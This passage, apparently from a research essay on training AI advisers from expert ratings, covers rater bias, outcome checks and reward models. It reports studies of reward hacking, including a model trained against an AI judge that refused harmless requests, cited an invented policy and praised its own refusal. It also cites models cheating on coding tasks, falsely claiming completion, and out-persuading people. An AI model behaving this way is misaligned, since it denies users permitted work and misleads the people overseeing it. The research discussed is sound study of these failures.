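score = rater's severity + policy + βS + γA + δF

S is 1 for sound reasoning and 0 for flawed reasoning. A ranges from −1 (the rater rejects the recommendation) to 1 (the rater fully accepts it). F is 1 if the rater has often seen the recommendation before and 0 if not. β measures how much raters reward sound reasoning, γ measures conclusion bias, and δ measures the penalty for novelty. If all the raters have the same opinion of the recommendation, the developer can't separate γ from the effect of the recommendation itself, but the averages in the table will still show the bias.

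The equation also helps with the trade-off that Li found. Suppose a specialist adds 3 points for sound reasoning and 1.5 for a familiar conclusion, while an outsider adds 0.5 for sound reasoning and nothing for familiarity. The specialist is more biased, but still scores a sound, unfamiliar memo 1.5 points above a flawed, familiar one. The outsider scores it only 0.5 points higher, a difference that random error could easily reverse, so the developer should keep the specialist. Four scores are far too few to estimate these figures for one person, so in practice the developer would compare groups of raters or collect more scores from the people who do most of the rating.

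**Size and cost.** Forty raters scoring four memos each would supply 160 scores, or 40 for each cell. If individual scores typically vary by 2 points, the estimated effect of familiarity would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, small enough to detect an effect of 1.6. The comparison between 6.1 and 5.9 would have a margin of about 0.9, too large to show which of those memos the panel preferred. At 43 minutes for each memo and $150 an hour, the audit would cost about $17,000. Including more policies would make the result more general, and the developer could do this without adding rating time by giving different raters different sets of four memos.

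### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Scoring the reasoning first.** Mahoney suggested asking referees to judge a paper's relevance and method without seeing its results. His own experiment gives this mixed support. Referees who saw no results rated the method 3.4, between the other groups' 4.2 and 2.4, so hiding the results does seem to reduce bias in both directions. But they recommended the paper about as strongly as referees who saw favourable results, and one remarked that only a particular outcome would be worth publishing. Some people evidently fill in the missing conclusion. Hiding results also doesn't improve reliability. Across all the groups, agreement about the method was close to zero (an intraclass correlation of 0.03), although the referees had predicted 0.69.

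Some journals now accept papers based on their plans, before anyone has collected the data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 such papers in psychology with 152 ordinary ones. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the papers accepted in advance and 96% of the others. The difference is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure reviewers' bias alone, because researchers chose which route to take and may have chosen advance acceptance for riskier ideas.

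A memo's reasoning usually reveals its recommendation, even if the developer deletes the last paragraph. A better method is to show raters only the premises and figures, ask which recommendation these support, and lock the answers before revealing the memo's own. A rater who writes "do not require testing" after seeing that delay costs 8 units will find it awkward to praise a memo that uses the same figures to recommend testing.

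**Raters with opposed views.** Averaging the scores of equal numbers of supporters and opponents removes bias only if supporters overrate a memo by as much as opponents underrate it, and they may not. If five supporters add 1.5 points and five opponents subtract 0.5, the average is still half a point too high. Koehler's sceptics and parapsychologists may also have been biased by different amounts. Opposed panels do little to protect novel recommendations, because an idea that nobody has heard of has no supporters to recruit. Their main advantage is that a developer who sees a wide gap between the two groups' scores knows that opinions about the conclusion are affecting the ratings.

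**Rating single arguments.** Cooper and colleagues report that the LMCA raters agreed on the strength of one critique despite disagreeing about its conclusion, but had difficulty rating some others. Another critique targets the position that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. It relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms a particular person, and the child born deaf would otherwise never have existed. Many people find that view appealing, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Raters did not always agree on whether to score the critique at face value or in light of those objections. They also found that their own intuitions affected their scores for arguments built on imagined cases, even when they tried to allow for other people's intuitions.

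Narrow questions should help more when the developer supplies the background. A rater could be given the staffing objection to the testing memo and the best reply to it, then judge how much of the objection still holds. Koehler's finding that narrow judgments showed less bias supports this approach. The typing error in Mahoney's study is a warning, though, because people who have stopped looking for mistakes give a different answer even to a question as narrow as whether the numbers add up.

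**Imagining the opposite result.** In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased made little difference. Asking them whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. The participants were not experts, but the instruction takes a minute and a developer can add it to any of the other methods. Experts scoring the testing memo would ask themselves whether they would give the same reasoning the same mark if it opposed the requirement.

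No one has established how well these remedies work on experts rating policy memos, so the developer should test them within the audit by giving a remedy to a randomly chosen half of the raters. A useful remedy would reduce the effect of a familiar recommendation, say from 1.6 points to 0.5, while leaving the effect of sound reasoning at 1.4. Detecting that improvement reliably would take at least 320 scores, twice as many as the basic audit needs. If both effects shrank, the remedy might only have made raters more reluctant to use the whole scale.

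## Checking expert ratings against later outcomes

An audit can show that a panel rewards sound reasoning even when it dislikes the conclusion, but not that highly rated memos lead to better results. Nobody can compare the testing memo's whole recommendation with what would have happened otherwise, but later events do show whether parts of a memo were right, and the developer can check whether the ratings predicted this. In similar checks on research ideas, web pages and new businesses, expert ratings have often predicted the results poorly.

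### Extracting a memo's forecasts

The testing memo might say that industry resistance is likely and that testing should not cause serious delays. Nobody can score either statement as written, so someone other than the memo's author has to turn them into questions with a date and a number, such as whether at least two large developers will publicly oppose the requirement within six months, or whether the median test will take less than six weeks in the first year. If the memo gives no probability, two readers can separately estimate the probability the wording implies and drop the statement if their estimates are far apart. Every memo on the topic should be scored on the same questions, because otherwise a memo with only near-certain predictions will look the most accurate.

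Once the outcomes are known, the developer can compare the memos' Brier scores with the experts' ratings, as in the trial of superforecasters and subject experts. But some forecasts can be scored only if the government takes the advice. For example, nobody will learn how long the tests take in a country that never requires them. If ministers mostly adopt memos that experts rated highly, the developer will have few outcomes from low-rated memos for comparison. A high rating can also help a plan succeed, because the ministry may give it a bigger budget. The developer can avoid both problems by using forecasts that don't depend on adoption, or reduce the second by keeping the ratings from the ministry.

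Even perfect forecasts would not prove that a recommendation is right. Suppose two memos both give a 90% chance that developers will oppose a testing requirement and an 80% chance that the median test will take less than six weeks. Both events happen, so each memo gets an excellent Brier score of 0.025, the average of 0.1² and 0.2². The first memo estimates that testing cuts the risk of an incident from 10% to 5%, which is worth 5 units against a loss of 3 from delay, so it recommends the requirement. The second estimates that testing cuts the risk only to 8%, which is worth 2 units, so it opposes the requirement. At most one recommendation can be right, but we can't tell which from the scores, because the recommendations depend on different estimates of the risk reduction, which no event will reveal.

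### Research ideas before and after testing

AI research allows a quicker check, since a few months of work can show whether an idea succeeds. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea on a topic they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the method. Another 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores on a 1–10 scale.

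| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas above the human ones on every measure. Afterwards the human ideas had higher average scores, though that lead could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores, and chance is a much less likely explanation for that difference. Training a model on the early ratings would have taught it to produce more ideas like the ones whose scores later fell more.

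Within each group, the early scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For effectiveness scores, it was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. The groups are so small that a true correlation of 0.3 would be consistent with all four figures. Noise in the ratings also lowers the correlation. If both sets of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, even ideas whose true quality never changed would show a correlation of only 0.5. The later scores are still ratings, although the reviewers had seen experimental results.

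The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. At the idea stage, some reviewers gave scores on the assumption that the method would work. Once reviewers had results, they noticed weak comparisons, high computing requirements and improvements too small to matter. The researchers had replaced expensive human studies with automatic scoring in six of the AI projects, but leaving those projects out did not change the findings.

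Experts reading the testing memo may similarly assume that the institute can hire the staff it needs. The developer can ask them to judge separately how likely the institute is to carry out the plan and how good the plan would be if it did.

### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared expert judgments with outcomes that didn't depend on reviewers. The team collected pairs of ideas that a published paper had tested against each other, and counted the idea that did better on more benchmarks as the winner. Twenty-five language technology researchers judged 45 pairs, with five judging each pair. The majority picked the winner 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was only 60% even when counting just the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in. The experts often favored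 a mathematically complex idea when the simpler one was better.

The experts sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only a little more often than chance would produce. Each person's own vote helps to form the majority, so five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The 75.1% figure therefore does not show strong agreement on wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system picked the winner in 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. The experts' set had only 45 pairs, which Wen and colleagues had chosen to be difficult, so the experts' and the system's scores on it each have a margin of error of about 15 points. On the larger set, leading models without the extra training did no better than chance, so the trained model did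 learn something from the earlier results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. Someone training a model to give policy advice can't copy this approach directly, because nobody has an archive of thousands of policies tested against their alternatives.

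A study of web pages gives a clearer example of shared bias. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and measures which does better, so it observes the results of both. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners to predict the winners of 50 such tests from images of the pages. They agreed well with one another (average kappa 0.53) but not with the real results (kappa −0.03). They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were confident. Their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 tests.

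If n raters' answers have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Dooskin estimated ρ at 0.54, so the 15 practitioners were equivalent to about 1.8 independent raters. Dooskin works for a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and describes the result as exploratory. Old and new page versions won equally often in this set, although new versions won 76% of the time in the catalogue the tests came from. The practitioners therefore gained nothing from knowing that new versions usually win.

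### Judges of new ventures

Business plans resemble strategic advice more closely, since a judge has to weigh technology, customers, money and people together. But investors' approval brings money and contacts, which help a business succeed whether or not the investors judged it well. *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) mostly avoids this problem by studying a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The service sends short summaries of new ventures to experienced entrepreneurs and executives, who say which ones they would like to help. Founders never learn how many mentors were interested, and each venture starts with two to four mentors regardless.

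Of 652 ventures, 22.4% reached the market. A venture was 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so for each one-standard-deviation increase in mentors' interest. That interest predicted success in fields that depend heavily on research, but not in consumer websites or business software. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, the published version with 537 ventures and 251 experts, likewise reports that experts could pick out the better ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in software or consumer products.

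In the 2015 version, most of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's field. But few mentors had experience in the field, so the result may reflect the advantage of a large and varied group.

Judges did worse in a Nigerian business plan competition studied in McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*. The judges' scores had no correlation with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the entrepreneurs, such as age and ability, had some predictive power, but machine learning added little. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, a single test of abstract reasoning often did just as well.

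Disagreement between judges may be informative. Gius (2025), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied 2,650 startups in 67 competitions. Startups that divided the judges more tended to raise more money, earn more revenue and have a better chance of a successful sale or stock market listing, especially if their idea was unusual. Gius's explanation is that an idea everyone likes gives a business no advantage over its competitors. This explanation doesn't apply to a ministry, which isn't trying to beat rivals to an opportunity. But the result is still a reason not to discard every memo on which experts disagree, as TASTE's filters would.

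*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well people and AI models predicted which of 30 technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries. The combined ranking from 346 managers put 56% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best of three trained investors and 79% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thirty projects are too few to separate that model reliably from the best investor, and the amount a project raises measures its appeal to backers, not whether the product works. In an earlier study, Csaszar and other researchers found that models' scores for startup pitches correlated with venture capitalists' scores. Csaszar and colleagues point out that shared biases could produce such agreement.

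### The research-pitch study

Journals provide a much larger record of judgments. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, first released in March 2026, Gong, Li and Zhou tested whether models could learn from this record. They sorted 120 management articles, published after June 2025 in 19 journals, into four quality tiers of 30 by the journal's standing. They reduced each article to a pitch that gave its research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal.

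Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members gave 384 ratings, and 174 junior researchers gave 2,530. Gong and colleagues also trained four models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers. The table shows how often each group chose the right tier. The majority-vote figures exclude pitches with tied votes.

| Who or what chose the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
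| Eleven leading AI models of early 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Models trained on publication records | 55.0% to 59.2% |

Seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which raters were accurate. The editors' agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (kappa = 0.047), but Krippendorff's alpha, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.307. They shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

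The leading models also had trouble with the boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, although a quarter of the pitches belonged there. When Gong and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two pitches, the gap between trained and untrained models was much smaller. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after, while other leading models scored between 74% and 79%. Much of the benefit of training on the four-tier task therefore probably came from learning where the tiers begin and end.

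Training on publication records worked in all seven other social sciences that Gong and colleagues tried. The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration, the field closest to the ministry's memo, and 85.5% in psychology. In management, a model trained to reason step by step before answering reached only 40.3%. Unlike the editors' confidence, the trained models' confidence predicted whether their answers were right. Across the eight fields, the 10% of answers in which the models were most confident were correct 94.6% of the time on average.

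All these figures measure agreement with journals, which accept papers that editors and reviewers approve of. The tier is therefore another expert judgement, and matching it is weak evidence that a model recognises good research. If reviewers favour familiar conclusions, as Mahoney's referees did, a model that learns from their decisions will favour such conclusions too. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that tiers are a proxy and that models may inherit a preference for safe, conventional work.

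One argument that the models learned more than superficial cues is that untrained models did poorly. But training could have taught the models which topics and phrases go with which tier, and an untrained model may not know these cues. When the pitches were shortened, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a much smaller version's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that the smaller model relied heavily on wording. The standard also changes over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent papers.

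The comparison with people is also uneven because the editors who accepted the articles had read the methods and results, which the raters could not see. Every pitch came from a published article, so the test did not measure whether raters could recognise rejected work. The raters scored poorly at guessing a paper's journal from its central idea, but they may still be good judges of a full paper.

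A ministry's archive of memos that ministers accepted or rejected is a similar record. A model trained on it would learn what ministers accept, including any preference for cheap plans or plans that make the government look good.

### Historical cases

The developer can also avoid the wait by using decisions whose results are already known. For example, experts would read the papers that officials had when they decided whether to license an earlier technology, and rate competing memos on that decision. The developer would then compare the ratings with what happened.

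Hindsight bias is the main hazard with human raters. People who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable, and the evidence that pointed towards it stands out to them. An expert who knows that a regulator approved a harmful drug may praise a memo that warned against approval, even if its reasons were poor. Removing names and dates helps, and raters should say afterwards whether they recognised the case. Dooskin excluded participants' answers about tests they recognised, and Wen and colleagues excluded three judgments by experts who had read about both ideas. The developer can measure the remaining bias by telling a random half of the raters the outcome and comparing their scores with those of the other half.

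The choice of cases can also mislead. People remember disasters and triumphs, so a set of famous cases would favor memos that predict dramatic events. A random sample of all the licensing decisions a regulator made over some period is safer.

An AI model's training data may include the outcome of a case, so the model could score well by recalling what happened. Changing a few names is unlikely to disguise a well-known case. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on pairs of ideas, at least one of which was published after its training data ended, and limited its searches to older papers. Gong and colleagues also used recent articles but warn that they could not check what commercial models had been trained on. Csaszar and colleagues had the strongest safeguard of the three, because they registered every prediction before the fundraising closed. Historical cases are therefore more useful for testing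 human raters than for testing models, which should be tested on events that have not happened yet.

### When to trust expert intuition

Experts' mixed record fits the account in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied professionals, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. The two psychologists started from opposite views of intuition but agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for the cues experts notice to predict what happens, and a chance for experts to learn those regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate. Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right, which is consistent with the confident mistakes of Dooskin's practitioners.

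Judgments about AI policy meet these conditions to very different degrees. The assessments below are rough.

| Judgment in the testing memo | Are the cues stable? | How soon do experts learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proposed test will run properly on a new model | Mostly, until model designs change | Within days |
| How long the institute will take to fill specialist posts | Fairly | Within months |
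| Whether courts will uphold a duty to submit models | Fairly, where similar cases exist | After years, if anyone sues |
| How developers will respond to the duty | Less so, with few companies and few such laws | Within months of a law |
| Whether testing will halve the risk of a serious incident | Unknown | Never |

The developer should give more weight to how many comparable judgments an expert has seen resolved than to years in the field. An engineer who has run hundreds of tests has had the practice needed to develop sound intuition. A former minister with thirty years' experience may have learned a great deal about getting a law passed but almost nothing about whether such laws prevent accidents, because nobody ever found out whether they did.

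The patterns experts have learned can also stop holding. An engineer's sense of which models are dangerous comes from past models and may mislead when a new one has different abilities. When the outcomes of the memo's forecasts become known, the developer can provide some of the missing feedback by sending raters those outcomes alongside their original scores.

### Errors that outcomes can correct

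Outcome checks work best on errors that recur. If experts rated a set of memos highly, but events the memos gave an 80% chance happened only 60% of the time, the panel has been rewarding overconfidence. The developer can show raters this record and rely less on their ratings of similar forecasts. The checks can also reveal that raters regularly accept hiring plans that institutes fail to meet, or overlook faults in plans written in a confident style. They reveal even biases that every rater shares, because events don't depend on the panel's opinion.

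Later outcomes can't be used to check value weights. For example, observing that testing delayed new products by four months doesn't establish whether the ministry should count that delay as a loss of 3 units or 8.

Rare disasters supply too few outcomes to check ratings against. If requiring testing cut a country's five-year risk of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, a study would usually be expected to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That would take about 430 countries that require testing and another 430 that don't, but the world has fewer than 200 countries.

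The developer can check some of the steps that are supposed to prevent a disaster. For example, engineers could plant ten dangerous abilities in models and count how many the institute finds when it tests them. If it finds only two, experts who rated the proposed tests highly were wrong about that part of the memo. If it finds nine, the tests can detect known dangers, but their effect on incidents still depends on whether developers fix what the institute finds and whether the next danger resembles the planted ones.

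## Training on the ratings and testing the result

Most outcomes arrive long after a developer wants to start training, so the model will learn from ratings that still contain random error and shared bias. Random error mainly increases the number of ratings needed, but shared bias changes what the model learns, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct it.

### The cost of random error

Suppose that when two memos are otherwise similar, the one with a staffing plan really is better 60% of the time. With perfect raters, memos with a plan would win 60% of comparisons. Now suppose raters pick the better memo with probability p, and their errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The winning margin over 50% shrinks from 10 points to (2p − 1) × 10 points. Because the uncertainty in a measured share falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, the number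 of labels the developer needs grows by about:

1 / (2p − 1)²

The table shows how many comparisons would put the measured share two standard errors above 50%.

| Rater accuracy | Wins for memos with a staffing plan | Comparisons needed | Multiple of the perfect case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 100 | 1 |
| 80% | 56% | 280 | 3 |
| 62% | 52.4% | 1,740 | 17 |

The lower two accuracies, 80% and 62%, come from applying the agreement formula to agreement rates of 68% and 53%. A rater who is right 62% of the time is better value than one who is right 80% of the time only if their labels cost less than about a sixth as much.

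Experiments confirm that reward models can tolerate a lot of random error if they have enough labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels random scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a test of whether it prefers the better of two answers. That was close to its score without added noise. With half the labels random, it scored 75.7%, and with all of them random, 53.2%, about what guessing would give. Making half the labels random halves the margin, so by the formula the developer would need four times as many labels. The small drop in score suggests that this reward model had more labels than it needed, which may not be true for a developer with a few thousand expert judgments.

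A developer who checks only a model's accuracy on data like its training data can also miss the damage done by bad labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports on models trained with an extra kind of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger. Flipping half of these labels at random removed all the information in them, and the trained models wrote worse answers. Yet one version predicted preferences no less accurately on data like its training data.

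*CleanRM* (2026) points out that the error rate in preference data differs from one item to the next, while most methods for correcting noisy labels assume a single rate. The formula also assumes a single rate. Suppose experts are right about 95% of easy pairs of memos and 55% of hard ones. Their average accuracy of 75% implies that the developer needs four times as many labels, but the easy pairs need only 1.2 times as many and the hard ones need 100 times as many. A developer who relied on the average would therefore learn almost nothing from the hard pairs.

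Nobody knows how many errors ordinary preference data contains. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons, as suspicious. A flagged label may still be right, because the software can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual but reasonable preference. If all the flagged labels were wrong, the developer would need about 21 times as many labels as with perfect raters.

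If raters are wrong more than half the time on a certain kind of memo, extra labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes errors in preference data to cognitive mistakes and social biases, and raters can easily share both.

### How selection increases shared bias

A simple model shows why shared bias is harder to deal with. Let a memo's score be the sum of three independent parts:

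score = quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever all the raters wrongly reward, such as a familiar recommendation or a confident tone. Each part follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The adviser writes 16 memos, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in quality is therefore:

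1.77 × (variance of quality) / (standard deviation of the score)

The standard deviation of the score is √3, so quality rises by about 1.0. Bias has the same variance as quality, so it rises by the same amount. The table shows what happens when the developer improves the ratings.

| Ratings used to choose the memo | Gain in quality | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Average of four raters | 1.18 | 1.18 |
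| Average of unlimited raters | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One rater whose bias is half as large | 1.18 | 0.29 |

Adding raters increases both the quality and the bias of the chosen memo. Halving the bias in the ratings improves quality as much as quadrupling the number of raters does. The chosen memo then has only a quarter as much bias as it would with four times the raters. A developer who can afford either more raters or a less biased panel should usually choose the panel. A reward model trained on many labels already averages out much of the random error, so its results are closer to the third row of the table than to the first.

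In this model, quality keeps rising however hard the developer selects. In real training, quality can fall, because stronger selection finds rare outputs that score highly for bad reasons. Suppose one memo in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the reward model give full marks regardless of quality. The chance that at least one memo contains the phrase is only 1.6% among 16 memos but 99% among 5,000, and the developer will select that memo. Reinforcement learning then makes the phrase more common. This is why a reward model can look reliable early in training and fail later.

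### A judge trained on LMCA

In August 2026, researchers on the LMCA project reported a first attempt to turn its expert ratings into a judge that could supply rewards. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how they fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate critiques.

The model reads a position and a critique and returns a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning first. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. The researchers trained it to put most of its probability near the expert's rating, using a bell curve centred on that rating as the target. A near miss is therefore penalised only slightly, and the model can't do well by splitting its probability between 0 and 9 when the expert's rating is in the middle.

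They split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split. Measured by LMCA's weighted ranking error, all five judges beat the original model on critiques they had not seen. The judges closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which was allowed to reason before answering, and often matched the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One training set had only 343 critiques. At 5 to 15 minutes each and $150 an hour, those ratings would cost between $4,300 and $12,900. The judges could have improved further. When the researchers trained one for twelve passes through the data instead of three, its error fell from 0.076 to 0.053, compared with 0.111 for the original model. The twelve-pass run used fewer critiques because the researchers held some back, and they tried it on only one of the five splits.

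Most of the improvement came from rejecting weak critiques. One test set included 58 AI-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or less. The original model gave 29% of them at least 0.9, and it gave 10% of equally weak critiques written by people a score that high. The trained judge gave no critique in either group such a score. The difference between 29% and 10% may mean that the original model favored fluent AI prose. But the project had used AI judges to select which AI-written critiques entered LMCA, so the weak ones that got in were partly those that AI judges tend to overrate.

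This improvement would help early in training, when the adviser still writes many bad memos. It would help less once most memos are competent, because the judge then has to distinguish between memos in the middle of the score range, where the LMCA raters also had difficulty.

The researchers tested whether the trained judges had only learned the style of good critiques. When they reworded the critiques, the judges kept their advantage. Translating the critiques into Mandarin gave less consistent results, and two of the five judges did worse than the original model. The researchers tried longer training on one judge, and its Mandarin results improved, but it had already beaten the original model in Mandarin.

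Rewriting the critiques rules out some superficial explanations, but a paraphrase keeps the critique's conclusion, so a judge that had learned to favour conclusions the expert likes would pass this test easily. Nearly all of LMCA's ratings also come from one person or close colleagues, and the test critiques came from the same source as the training critiques. The results therefore show that a model can learn these raters' judgments, including any errors they share.

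Nobody had yet used the judge to train an adviser. The researchers call that a natural next step. They expect a major difficulty to be reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

### Models that learn to fool judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when models train against such judges. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, took the place of the human experts and scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three small language models for up to 1,200 steps with the judges' scores as rewards, and used gpt-oss-120b to score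 their answers to 1,000 new questions.

All the models trained against non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. Most of them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric for each question did not prevent it either, and neither did penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

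Before any model was trained against them, two judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well. One used rubrics but no reasoning and had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, and a smaller judge that reasoned had 0.893. Training against the first led to reward hacking, while training against the second produced models that gpt-oss-120b rated very highly. A developer therefore can't tell from agreement on a fixed test set how well a judge will work in training. The LMCA judge scores in a single step, so it more closely resembles the judges that failed. It was also trained almost entirely on scores, and in Ye and Benton's story experiments, judges trained on written criticism held up better than judges trained on scores alone.

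The high ratings from gpt-oss-120b were undeserved. One of the trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it replied that the platform's policy did not allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its answer, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that prohibited exactly what the user had requested. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern throughout the more than 100 answers they read. They rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to warn it about this pattern, but it still gave the answers high scores.

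The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 judged the model's answers better than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. The model's scores from gpt-oss-120b had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, as one would expect if the model had eventually produced a rare trick and training had then made it common.

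A human expert would reject a memo like that at once, and the study used small models and no human raters. It is still relevant to human panels because gpt-oss-120b supplied the labels and was also used as the final test, and its scores kept rising as the answers became useless. If a panel of experts has a blind spot that training can exploit, asking the same panel to score the trained model won't reveal it either.

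### Faults that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a set of memos contains 50 misquoted statutes, of which raters notice 90%, and 50 omitted staffing problems, of which they notice 10%. If training removes exactly the faults that raters notice, 5 misquoted statutes and 45 omitted staffing problems remain.

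| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misquoted statutes | 50 | 5 |
| Missing staffing problems | 50 | 45 |
| All faults | 100 | 50 |
| Share of faults that raters would notice | 50% | 18% |
| Faults that raters would miss | 50 | 41 |

A clean review is now much weaker evidence that the advice is sound, because raters would notice only 18% of the remaining faults. A ministry that learned to trust the panel when it caught half the faults would now trust it too much.

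One can accept all this and still think the training worthwhile, because it halved the number of faults and cut the number that raters would miss from 50 to 41. On this view, the concentration of the remaining faults among those raters miss is a problem for people who rely on the review, not for the quality of the advice. Human advisers also learn to please their clients, and ministries still benefit from hiring them.

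The disagreement then depends on whether training removes faults or hides them. A model penalised for misquoting statutes might learn to quote them correctly, or to describe the law so vaguely that no lawyer could call it wrong. In the example, training repaired 50 faults. If more than 9 of them came back in a form that raters can't see, raters would miss more faults than before, and if half did, they would miss 66.

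Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence of disguise. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In another, GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished a task in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike those that human reviewers have learned to look for, and to produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

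Better tools could help reviewers keep up. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they also read an AI-written critique. The same improvement would raise the 18% in the example to 27%, which still leaves most faults undetected, and summaries are much easier to check than policy memos. The argument doesn't rule out training on expert ratings, but a developer has to keep measuring how many faults the raters miss, because that number changes as the model improves.

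### Persuasion and self-preference

A model rewarded for approval may also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. AI systems are already very persuasive when asked to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK for their views on a policy before and after they discussed it by text with an AI system or a person. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In another experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

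AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The total number of claims was a better predictor of each group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants also could not tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the speaker had made things up.

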